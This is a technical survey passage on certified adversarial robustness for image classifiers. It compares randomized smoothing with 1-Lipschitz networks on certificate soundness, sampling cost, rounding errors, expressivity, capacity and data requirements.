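The procedure, called CERTIFY, does the following for each image:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
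4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would tend to overstate its share. If the candidate is wrong, the procedure nearly always abstains. A wrong candidate's true share is at most one half, so the bound can exceed one half only if the bound itself is wrong, which happens with probability at most α.

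Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the true share were below this bound, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one would be less than α. This holds for any number of copies and doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. The bound is about 98.9%, Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.29, and the certified radius is about 1.145. If we knew the true share was exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.163, so the uncertainty reduces it by less than 2%. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound is only 97.6% and the radius is 0.99.

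A deployed system may need only a label for most images. Cohen and colleagues provide a faster procedure for this, PREDICT, which compares the two most frequent classes and abstains unless a statistical test rules out a tie. If 100 votes split between two classes and α is 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and labelled 65% of images correctly.

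An attacker can make PREDICT abstain even within the certified radius, because the certificate applies to the ideal vote and PREDICT only samples it. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the top class with just over half of the votes. The ideal vote still returns the right class, but PREDICT will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead. In the example above, the top class is guaranteed at least 75% of the votes only up to a radius of about 0.81.

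### One image and a whole test set

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. It comes from the noise the procedure draws, so it holds for any image, even one an attacker chose, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise.

Errors add up over many images. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten wrong certificates on average, and Leino and colleagues point out that one should expect some in any set of thousands. The average may be lower than ten because, even when the bound on the vote share is slightly too high, the radius is wrong only if the base classifier is close to the worst case in the smoothing theorem. Ten errors would change the certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so that score is reliable even though one can't be confident that every certificate is correct.

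Dividing α by 10,000 is enough to be 99.9% sure that all 10,000 certificates are correct. This reduces the radius in the example from 1.145 to 1.133.

The formula that Cohen and colleagues give for unanimous votes contradicts a claim in the LiResNet paper. Hu and colleagues write there that the number of passes through the network "increases exponentially" as the allowed failure probability falls, and they cite Cohen and colleagues as the source.

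### The ceiling on the radius

If the candidate's true share is p, all n votes go to it with probability pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound is therefore the value of p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The certified radius can never exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

even for a classifier that labels every input "cat" and has an infinite true radius. The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001, along with the radius when the candidate gets 99% of the votes.

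| Noisy copies | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius | Radius with 99% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

With the usual 100,000 noisy copies of an image and σ = 0.25, no certified radius can exceed 0.95, so the certified accuracy curves drop to zero there.

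Solving for n gives the number of unanimous votes that a radius R requires:

n = ln(1/α) / ln(1/p), with p = Φ(R/σ).

The number of copies needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the failure probability. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number of copies, and lowering it to one in a billion triples the number. Cohen and colleagues also found in their ImageNet tests that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

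The number of votes needed grows steeply with the radius. At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 unanimous votes, 4σ takes 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. Cohen and colleagues round the number for 4σ to about 100,000. In practice, larger radii therefore require more noise, and the base classifier must remain accurate under that noise.

### Time per certificate

Cohen and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to certify a CIFAR-10 image in 15 seconds with a 110-layer network and an ImageNet image in 110 seconds with a 50-layer network. At the ImageNet rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 64 days. Hu and colleagues certified them with LiResNet in less than a minute. The ratio of these times is more than 90,000, about what one would expect from 100,000 passes per image against one, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ and the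 hardware may too.

Sampling is still slower than a single pass on newer hardware, partly because the base classifiers have also grown. On an A100, Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per image for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, where the base classifier was a vision transformer. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, smoothing took 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image even with the small network SqueezeNet.

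How much this matters depends on who needs the certificate. A laboratory estimating a model's certified accuracy can wait or test fewer images, but a vehicle that needs a certified radius for every camera frame can do neither. Some systems need a label every time but a certificate only occasionally, and PREDICT may be fast enough for them.

### Both certificates on the same network

Most comparisons of the two methods use a different network for each, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the certificate or the classifier. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment that avoids this problem. The task is to label every pixel of an image, for instance as road or pedestrian. They score a method by its certified pixel accuracy, a lower bound on the share of pixels that stay correctly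 labelled under any perturbation within a given radius. Pixels on which smoothing abstains count as errors.

For a Lipschitz network, each correctly labelled pixel gets a certified radius from its own margin, as an image does in classification. But the scores of all the pixels form one output vector, and the attacker must change them with a single perturbation. The attacker can flip several pixels only if the squared length of the perturbation is at least the sum of their squared radii. For example, a perturbation of length 0.1 can flip at most 25 pixels with a radius of 0.02 each, because 25 × 0.02² = 0.1². The program sorts the pixels by radius and, starting with the smallest, counts how many squared radii it can add before the sum exceeds the squared length of the perturbation.

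SegCertify, the smoothing method in the comparison, takes a vote at every pixel and certifies each one to the full radius. It also has to limit the chance of an error anywhere in the image, so each pixel must pass a much stricter test.

Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network on 128 × 128 pixel images from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, with a radius of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01. For each number of noisy copies, they used the best of seven noise levels. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies before it certified more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did, and at that point it took about 2,000 times as long per image.

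The experiment also shows that smoothing can give stronger certificates than the Lipschitz bound, even on a network designed for that bound. This is limited evidence that the Lipschitz bound is loose, because the two certificates apply to different classifiers. The Lipschitz certificate covers the network itself, while the smoothing certificate covers a vote over noisy copies of the input, which may be more robust. The figure of 1,000 copies also does not carry over to image classification, where smoothing takes one vote instead of thousands and the Lipschitz certificate gains nothing from a shared budget.

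In a second comparison, Massena and colleagues used a separate network for each method. They tested on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with a failure probability of 0.001.

| Radius | Method | Passes per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
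| 0.1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

Massena and colleagues conclude that smoothing takes about 600 times as long to match the Lipschitz bound. But doubling the number of passes from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so most of the minute that smoothing takes must be spent on other work, presumably the statistical tests for a million pixels. A faster implementation of these tests could narrow the gap considerably.

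The ceiling causes the jump in accuracy between 60 and 120 passes. Spreading a failure probability of 0.001 over a million pixels leaves about one in a billion for each. By the formula above, a radius of 0.17 then requires 95 unanimous votes at σ = 0.2 and 62 at σ = 0.3. With only 60 votes, σ = 0.4 was the lowest noise level in the test that could certify anything, and the network did much worse under that much noise.

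A certificate can be fast to compute but too weak to be useful. Massena and colleagues also trained a Lipschitz network to find polyps in endoscopy images. One pass took about 0.05 seconds, fast enough to assist a surgeon during a procedure. At a radius of 0.1, however, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels. They acknowledge that Lipschitz networks struggle to match the best smoothed segmentation models when those models can use many samples.

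### Cheaper sampling

Defenders of smoothing can reply that 100,000 copies are rarely necessary. Checking only whether an image has a certified radius of at least 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a lower bound of 84%, and 40 unanimous votes are enough for that. A radius of 1.0 at the same σ requires 301 unanimous votes.

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) fix the radius in advance and sample in stages, so that easy images need few noisy copies and only difficult ones need the full number. Each check of the votes adds a chance of error, so a valid method has to keep the combined failure probability below α. Horváth and colleagues describe their scheme as statistically sound and report that it needs up to 55 times fewer samples. The saving applies only to a preset radius, so it does not help with finding the largest radius for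 each image.

Randomized smoothing can also average the scores of several networks. The average varies less between noisy copies of an input than a single network's scores do, which raises the top class's share of the votes. Ensembles of three to ten networks increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over their best member. To limit the extra computation, a few members run first, and the rest run only if those disagree.

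A base classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can also reduce the number of samples that randomized smoothing needs. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) average the class probabilities that the network gives for the noisy copies, whereas CERTIFY counts one vote per copy. If such a probability has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². When L is small, the probabilities are therefore similar across copies, and a few copies are enough to estimate the average well.

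To benefit from this, the lower bound has to take the observed variance into account. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound for averages, does not. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, it subtracts about 0.006 from the average whatever the variance. Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which subtracts

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the variance in the sample. If S is 0.0001, this comes to only 0.0003. The result is still a probabilistic certificate, but it shows that one can combine the two approaches. Delattre and colleagues warn that too strict a limit on the Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy.

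Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing replaces the noisy passes with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how noise would affect the features before the last layer, assuming they change linearly with the input. It treats the resulting class scores as normally distributed and approximates the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often the top class has the highest probability, and puts the count into the usual bound and radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, roughly a tenth of the time for standard smoothing.

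The paper says that the method preserves formal guarantees, but its argument does not support this. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes under noise. The smoothing theorem applies only to the real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little, but they do not specify the constant in this result, and the radius formula does not correct for the remaining error. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28.

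The results reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggest that its error is large. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, standard smoothing of a network trained without noise correctly classified and certified only 8.4% of images at radius zero. For the same architecture, also trained without noise, the reported figure for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing was 85.4%. Both figures are meant to describe the votes of such a network under the same noise, and the first can't be far off because it is based on 100,000 real samples. The radii from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are therefore estimates, and its scores are not comparable with certified accuracy.

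The same comparison includes a rigorous alternative from Voráček (2024). It uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid no matter how often one checks them, so sampling can stop early. The time per image fell to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 stayed within half a percentage point of standard smoothing. Valid methods can therefore cut the time by a factor of roughly five to fifty, but a Lipschitz network is still much faster.

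### When a deterministic certificate is wrong

A Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling, but it is valid only if the program computes the Lipschitz bound and the class scores correctly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the published code for GloRo Nets, the networks with an abstention class, certify predictions that were not robust.

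The first was a bug in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This makes no meaningful difference to the network's Lipschitz constants, but the program computed much smaller ones. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could use this bug to publish a fragile model that passes as robust.

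The second bug was in the check of individual predictions. If all the class scores were equal, the program certified the prediction at every radius, although the margin was zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that produce equal scores, and Tobler and colleagues found some for models trained on three datasets, including CIFAR-10. The third problem was rounding, which could make the program compute a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero for networks with very small weights.

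Even without bugs, GloRo's method of estimating each layer's Lipschitz constant, power iteration, is unsound in principle because it approaches the constant from below. The errors multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the product is 18% too low and the certified radii are 22% too large. In practice, enough iterations can make the error negligible, but power iteration gives no guarantee of how many are enough.

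Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the true value from above, which Brau and colleagues identify as Gram iteration. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is never smaller than the largest one. Replacing the matrix W with WᵀW squares every singular value, so the largest becomes more dominant. The program then takes the Frobenius norm of the new matrix and undoes the squaring with a root. For a layer with singular values 2 and 1, the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. The certificate is valid even if the program stops early.

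This takes more computation than power iteration, but it runs only once, after training. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks a mathematical proof that the code is correct, and they used exact fractions to avoid rounding. The certifier handles dense ReLU networks and is not a general replacement for the software behind the large convolutional models. They acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. For example, a certifier that takes the class scores as given cannot correct rounding errors made in computing them.

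Such errors can matter at low precision. The bfloat16 format, in which LipNeXt trains, keeps eight significant binary digits, so numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. If a program stored class scores of this size in bfloat16, rounding could change a margin by up to 1/16, or about 0.06. Certifying a radius of 36/255 takes a margin of only 0.20. A sound certificate would therefore need the final scores at higher precision and an upper bound on the norms of the weights as stored.

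### Rounding errors in smoothing

Floating-point error, like sampling error, can invalidate a smoothing certificate. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed an example in which the certified radius is 1.26 but a perturbation of length 0.8 changes the prediction. They used the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

The theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so that no base classifier can reliably tell which image a copy came from. But a computer rounds every noisy value, and the rounding depends on the original value. For example, a noisy value close to zero can have many more binary places if the original was 0 than if it was 1. A base classifier could use these last digits to recognise the original image and vote accordingly. The theorem is meant to give a valid radius for any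 base classifier, so one such classifier is enough to show that the guarantee can fail on a computer.

An ordinary trained network is unlikely to behave like this, and the practical effect appears to be small. Voráček and Hein propose a sound version of smoothing that needs only fair coin flips and runs at about the same speed when the inputs take a limited set of values, as 8-bit images do. For the image classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those of the usual procedure. As with the first GloRo bug, the main danger is a model designed to deceive the certifier.

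## Whether a Lipschitz bound limits accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz network usually classifies fewer unperturbed images correctly than an ordinary network. There are three possible reasons. The bound may exclude accurate classifiers, in which case no new layer or loss would help. It may allow accurate classifiers but exclude any that are also robust. Or accurate and robust 1-Lipschitz networks may exist but training may fail to find them, which more data, larger networks or better losses could fix. Randomized smoothing puts no bound on the base classifier, but the same questions apply to the majority vote it takes over noisy copies of the input.

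### Accuracy alone

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, show with a single division that the bound excludes no accurate classifier. Take a network with Lipschitz constant L and divide all its class scores by L. The new network has a constant of 1, and every image keeps its label, because the same class still has the highest score. Accuracy doesn't change, and neither does the true distance from each image to the nearest point where the label flips. (The argument covers networks with attention too, because colour values are limited in size.)

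Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz but no more robust, because the margin shrinks by the same factor. The ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined had a margin of 10.2 at one image, and the margin fell so fast as the image changed that the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. Dividing by that constant leaves a margin of at most 0.10 and a certified radius of at most 0.07, the same limit as before the division.

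Small margins also affect training. If the ResNet's answer was correct and only the top two classes count, its cross-entropy rises from about 0.00004 to 0.64 after the division, close to the 0.69 that results from giving both classes equal probability. Standard cross-entropy therefore hardly distinguishes an accurate 1-Lipschitz network from a guess, and it can favour larger margins on easy images over correct answers on hard ones.

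Béthune and colleagues blame this loss for much of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. To fix this, they multiply the scores by a number τ inside the loss, which has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. Their τ is the inverse of the temperature t that Prach and Lampert use. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network of 0.4 million parameters. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it got 99.96% of them right. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network had to memorise the images, which takes a very intricate decision boundary.

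Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built a 1-Lipschitz architecture and trained it with different losses. One loss gave a clean accuracy of 93.2%, and another gave a certified accuracy of 61.7% at radius 36/255. The architecture can therefore reach high clean accuracy, but the network that reached 93.2% was trained for accuracy rather than certificates.

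At the opposite extreme, with τ close to zero, training maximises the average margin, counting the margin of a wrong answer as negative. This can lower accuracy unnecessarily. Suppose ten images lie on a number line. Class A has two at 0 and three at 2, and class B has one at 1 and four at 3. The classifier predicts A when its score is positive. A zigzag score that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 has slope 1, labels all ten images correctly and certifies each at radius 0.5. The straight line 2.5 − x gets the image at 1 wrong, but its average margin is 0.7 because the two images at 0 have margins of 2.5. The straight line therefore does better under a loss based on average margin. Both scores satisfy the Lipschitz bound, so the lost accuracy comes from the loss.

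### Accuracy and robustness together

Whether one classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose that any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. Let each class's score be minus the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class. Each image then scores 0 for its own class and at most −2r for every other class, so its margin is at least 2r. Moving the input changes each score by at most the distance moved, and the difference between two scores by at most twice that. The margin therefore stays positive for any perturbation smaller than r, so this classifier labels every image correctly and certifies each one at radius r.

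If the closest pair of differently labelled images is 2r apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust beyond radius r at both, since the point halfway between them can have only one label.

Béthune and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang and co-authors (2020), as evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST are separated. Yang and co-authors conclude that robustness is not inherently at odds with accuracy. However, a finite set of distinct images always has some gap between classes, so the argument works only if the gap is large enough to be useful and also holds for new images. Prach and Lampert appeal to human vision, which is usually accurate and unaffected by small perturbations. This makes it likely that a robust classifier exists, but doesn't establish the radius at which it would be robust.

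Where classes touch or overlap, certified accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. For example, suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the number line and class B from 1 to 2. Perfect clean accuracy is possible, but at radius 0.1 no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 90%, because points near the boundary are too close to the other class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates such ceilings for several datasets, but measures perturbations by the largest change to any coordinate instead of the L2 norm. The ceilings were above the best certified accuracy on every dataset it compared. These ceilings apply to all classifiers, including smoothed ones, so overlap isn't a particular weakness of Lipschitz networks.

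### What networks with constrained layers can represent

The distance scores above are 1-Lipschitz functions, but they aren't networks. A 1-Lipschitz network gets its bound from limits on each layer, and these limits might exclude some functions that the overall bound allows.

Anil and colleagues proved that one family of 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as one likes, everywhere on a closed and bounded set of inputs. These networks use the activation GroupSort, which here sorts values in pairs. Each row of the first weight matrix has an L2 norm of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1.

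The proof relies on two properties of the family. A single linear layer can take any two values at any two points, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. And the maximum or minimum of two networks in the family is also in the family, because one can run the two side by side and sort their outputs. The approximation then goes as follows:

1. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a network that agrees with the target function at both x and y.
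2. Each of these networks is at most slightly too low near its own y. A finite number of such neighbourhoods covers the whole set, so the maximum of finitely many networks is nowhere much too low, and it still agrees with the target at x.
3. Repeat this for a finite number of points x and take the minimum of the results. The final network is nowhere much too low or too high.

The theorem covers L2 distances between inputs, although Brau and colleagues say that it belongs to L∞ geometry and doesn't transfer immediately to L2. It differs from practice in how it limits the weights. Practical L2 networks require that no singular value of a weight matrix exceeds 1. The proof fails under that rule because stacking two matrices that each satisfy it can produce a singular value of √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks that follow this rule can approximate every 1-Lipschitz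 function, but in their experiments they found none that these networks couldn't approximate.

Plain ReLU stacks with singular values of at most 1 can't reproduce |x| exactly, but a deep one can approximate it. If the input line is treated as two arms pointing in opposite directions in a plane, the network has to fold one arm onto the other to get |x|. A ReLU layer can turn one arm by a small angle without moving the other, but this multiplies the turned arm's length by the cosine of the angle. If N layers split the half-turn equally, the folded arm keeps a fraction cos(180°/N)^N of its length. That is 61% with 10 layers, 91% with 50 and 98% with 200, whereas GroupSort folds the line exactly in one layer. In the cone experiments of Anil and colleagues, going from three layers to seven raised the ReLU score from 0.51 to 0.60 in 128 dimensions, but only from 0.46 to 0.49 in 512.

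Residual connections remove the obstacle. In the residual layer x − 2Wᵀσ(Wx), let σ be ReLU and let W be the single row (−1/√2, 1/√2). This layer turns (3, 5) into (5, 3) and leaves (5, 3) unchanged, so it sorts its two inputs as GroupSort does. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* uses such layers to prove two theorems about single-output functions on a closed and bounded set.

The first theorem shows that ReLU residual networks of any width and depth can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. It requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't limit the norm of the first linear map. Existing networks of this type limit that norm to 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

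The second theorem constrains every layer explicitly and needs a width of d + 3 for d input coordinates, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. Its proof relies on the fact that any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network keeps the input x in d units and computes the linear functions one at a time, using three more units for the current linear function, the running minimum and the running maximum. Its depth therefore grows with the number of linear pieces. The design puts specially constrained linear maps between the sorting steps, and practical residual networks don't have this exact structure.

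A classifier with many classes has many outputs, and Brau and colleagues note that the general case is unresolved. The residual paper includes a version for several outputs, but its approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz, so it gives no certificate.

For separated classes, however, the theorems for single outputs are enough. A separate network for each class can approximate the distance score from the previous argument. If every score is accurate to within 0.01, the margin is at least 2r − 0.02. The difference between two scores still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the certified radius is at least r − 0.01. The network families in the theorems of Anil and colleagues and in the fixed-width residual theorem therefore contain accurate networks with nearly the best possible certificates. The theorems don't give a useful limit on how large those networks must be, or a way to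 train them.

### Capacity

In the Cholesky paper, Hu and colleagues argue that the main problem is that networks are too small. They cite a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, and a 2023 result by Leino that a tight Lipschitz certificate needs still more.

Geometry gives a reason to expect Leino's result. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU or GroupSort are piecewise linear, and a tight certificate requires the score to grow as fast as the distance to the decision boundary. Around a corner or a small enclosed class, the points at a given distance form a curve, which flat pieces can only approximate. In two dimensions, the maximum of 8 linear functions of slope 1 is at least 92% of the distance from a point in every direction, and with 16 functions it is at least 98%. In 3,072 dimensions, the maximum of two such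 functions per axis is only 1.8% of the distance in the worst direction. A deep network can have far more linear pieces than units, so this makes tight certificates harder to achieve but does not rule them out.

Hu and colleagues also found in practice that LiResNet, with about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, could not even overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suggested that any looseness in the bounds of individual layers compounds with depth, so a very deep network is constrained much more tightly than intended. They therefore added large dense layers at the end of the network.

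Prach and Lampert found the opposite. They trained a convolutional network with CPL layers and a fully connected network with AOL layers on CIFAR-10, without augmentation, for 3,000 epochs and with a loss that targeted a radius of 1. Both networks fitted the training images robustly, and the fully connected one certified almost all of them even at radius 1. Both did much worse on the test images.

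The training methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Augmentation makes memorising harder by changing each image every time the network sees it, and Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to take many epochs, so a network that underfits after ordinary training may still have enough capacity. At least for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, their result weakens Lai and colleagues' argument that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity for large margins everywhere. It doesn't show that the same networks could fit the full variety of possible images, and Prach and Lampert expect larger models to help once there is much more data.

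### Data

A network that fits the training images robustly but fails on new ones has a generalisation problem. To measure how much additional data would help, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. They doubled the number of epochs each time they halved the data, to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about five percentage points.

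Certified accuracy therefore follows an S-shaped curve, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images only over a middle range. It stays near chance with very little data, as in part of the CIFAR-100 experiment, and flattens as it approaches 100%, as on MNIST. At five percentage points per doubling, going from 61.7% to 90% would take 5.7 doublings, or about 2.5 million images instead of 50,000. This estimate is optimistic because the curve flattens.

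More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains levelled off. With long enough training, the convolutional and fully connected networks also performed about equally well, although convolutions are a great advantage in ordinary image classification. (Images from a diffusion model can supply some of the missing data, and Prach and Lampert found that the trend continues with them.)

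They also constructed a problem in which robustness requires vastly more data than accuracy. Every input has d − 1 coordinates that are either 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign determines the label, so an ordinary classifier can always be right by reading that sign. A robust classifier can't rely on the sign, because a tiny perturbation can set the last coordinate to zero. It has to learn the rule instead, and because the rule is arbitrary, the training examples don't help it label combinations that don't appear among them.

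With 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and no method can do better than guessing on the rest. Robust accuracy averaged over all possible rules is therefore below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule. The theorem applies to every learning algorithm, with or without a Lipschitz bound.

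CIFAR-10 resembles this problem to some extent. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 1,024 contain only 0.02% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these components reached 39% test accuracy (chance is 10%). If colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, this part of an image has a typical length of only 0.2, so a perturbation of 36/255 can remove most of it. Gaussian noise at the usual levels also drowns it out, so smoothing can't use it.

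The directions with the most variance had the opposite problem. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network could certify 97% of the training images from them, but even an ordinary network reached only 43% accuracy on the test set. Prach and Lampert then combined these 16 components with those from the 513th on and deliberately left out the middle. On these images, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy and a robust one only 35% certified accuracy. This shows that CIFAR-10 contains both kinds of feature, but the complete images, which include the middle components, may be easier than the constructed problem.

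The data shortage contradicts a more hopeful claim by Béthune and colleagues. They prove an upper bound on how much data 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin need. Because the bound doesn't depend on network size, they conclude that networks can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, so it guarantees nothing for images at any realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert's networks did overfit, even with large margins.

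Networks without a Lipschitz bound face a similar shortage when they need to be robust. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack, without a certificate. The work they cite extrapolates that reaching about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation. These results are for a different type of perturbation, so the percentages aren't comparable with L2 results, but a Lipschitz bound can't be what limits the accuracy of these networks.

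### When the vote erases a class

In randomized smoothing, the base classifier can have any decision boundary, but the vote averages over a neighbourhood and can remove small details. Suppose class A occupies the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, class B is everywhere else, and the base classifier is right at every point. At 0, class A's share of the vote is the probability that the noise is less than 0.25 in absolute value.

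| Noise level σ | Votes for A at the centre | Where the smoothed classifier answers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.8% | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 68.3% | −0.23 to 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 52.5% | −0.12 to 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 38.3% | nowhere |

At σ = 0.5, class A has disappeared, although the base classifier never makes a mistake.

A different base classifier can restore the region labelled A. If it predicts A from −0.38 to 0.38, which is wrong near the edges, the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5 is right everywhere. Smoothing can therefore represent this boundary too, but its certificate is poor. At the centre, the base classifier predicts A for 55% of noisy samples, which certifies a radius of 0.07. No other base classifier gives a larger radius there while keeping the smoothed boundary in the right place. The 1-Lipschitz score 0.25 − |x| certifies the full 0.25. Less noise would help here (σ = 0.1 certifies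 0.22), but other images may need more noise for larger radii.

Training on noisy copies doesn't produce the corrected base classifier. Suppose the data is spread evenly along the line and the training noise also has σ = 0.5. For any noisy value, the probability that it came from class A is at most 38%, so the classifier with the fewest training errors on single noisy copies never predicts A. For the vote to return A, the base classifier must sometimes predict A.

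The effect can be much stronger in high dimensions. If a class of CIFAR-10 images filled a ball of radius 25, almost all noisy copies of its centre at σ = 0.5 would land outside the ball, about 28 from the centre. The smoothed classifier would then never predict this class, even if the base classifier were right at every point. Real classes aren't balls, but this is another reason the base classifier has to recognise noisy images.

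Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that smoothing shrinks decision regions and that this makes accuracy differ between classes. They also showed that training with noise doesn't necessarily fix this, because the training objective differs from that of the vote. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) summarises their measurements for networks trained with noise. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% on the worst class, cats, and 92% on the best, while at a higher noise level it was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. Cats are hard for ordinary classifiers too, so shrinking may not explain the whole difference, but the gap grew from 25 points to 46 as the noise increased.

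## Small and large radii on CIFAR-10

More noise lets a smoothed classifier certify larger radii but lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. 1-Lipschitz networks have the same trade-off, which researchers control through the loss function. Certified accuracy at a single radius therefore depends on both the method and the radius the researchers were aiming for.

### What sets the shape of each curve

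Smoothing certifies a radius r only if the top class wins more than a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the votes. The table gives this fraction for the three noise levels σ that papers usually test on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84% |

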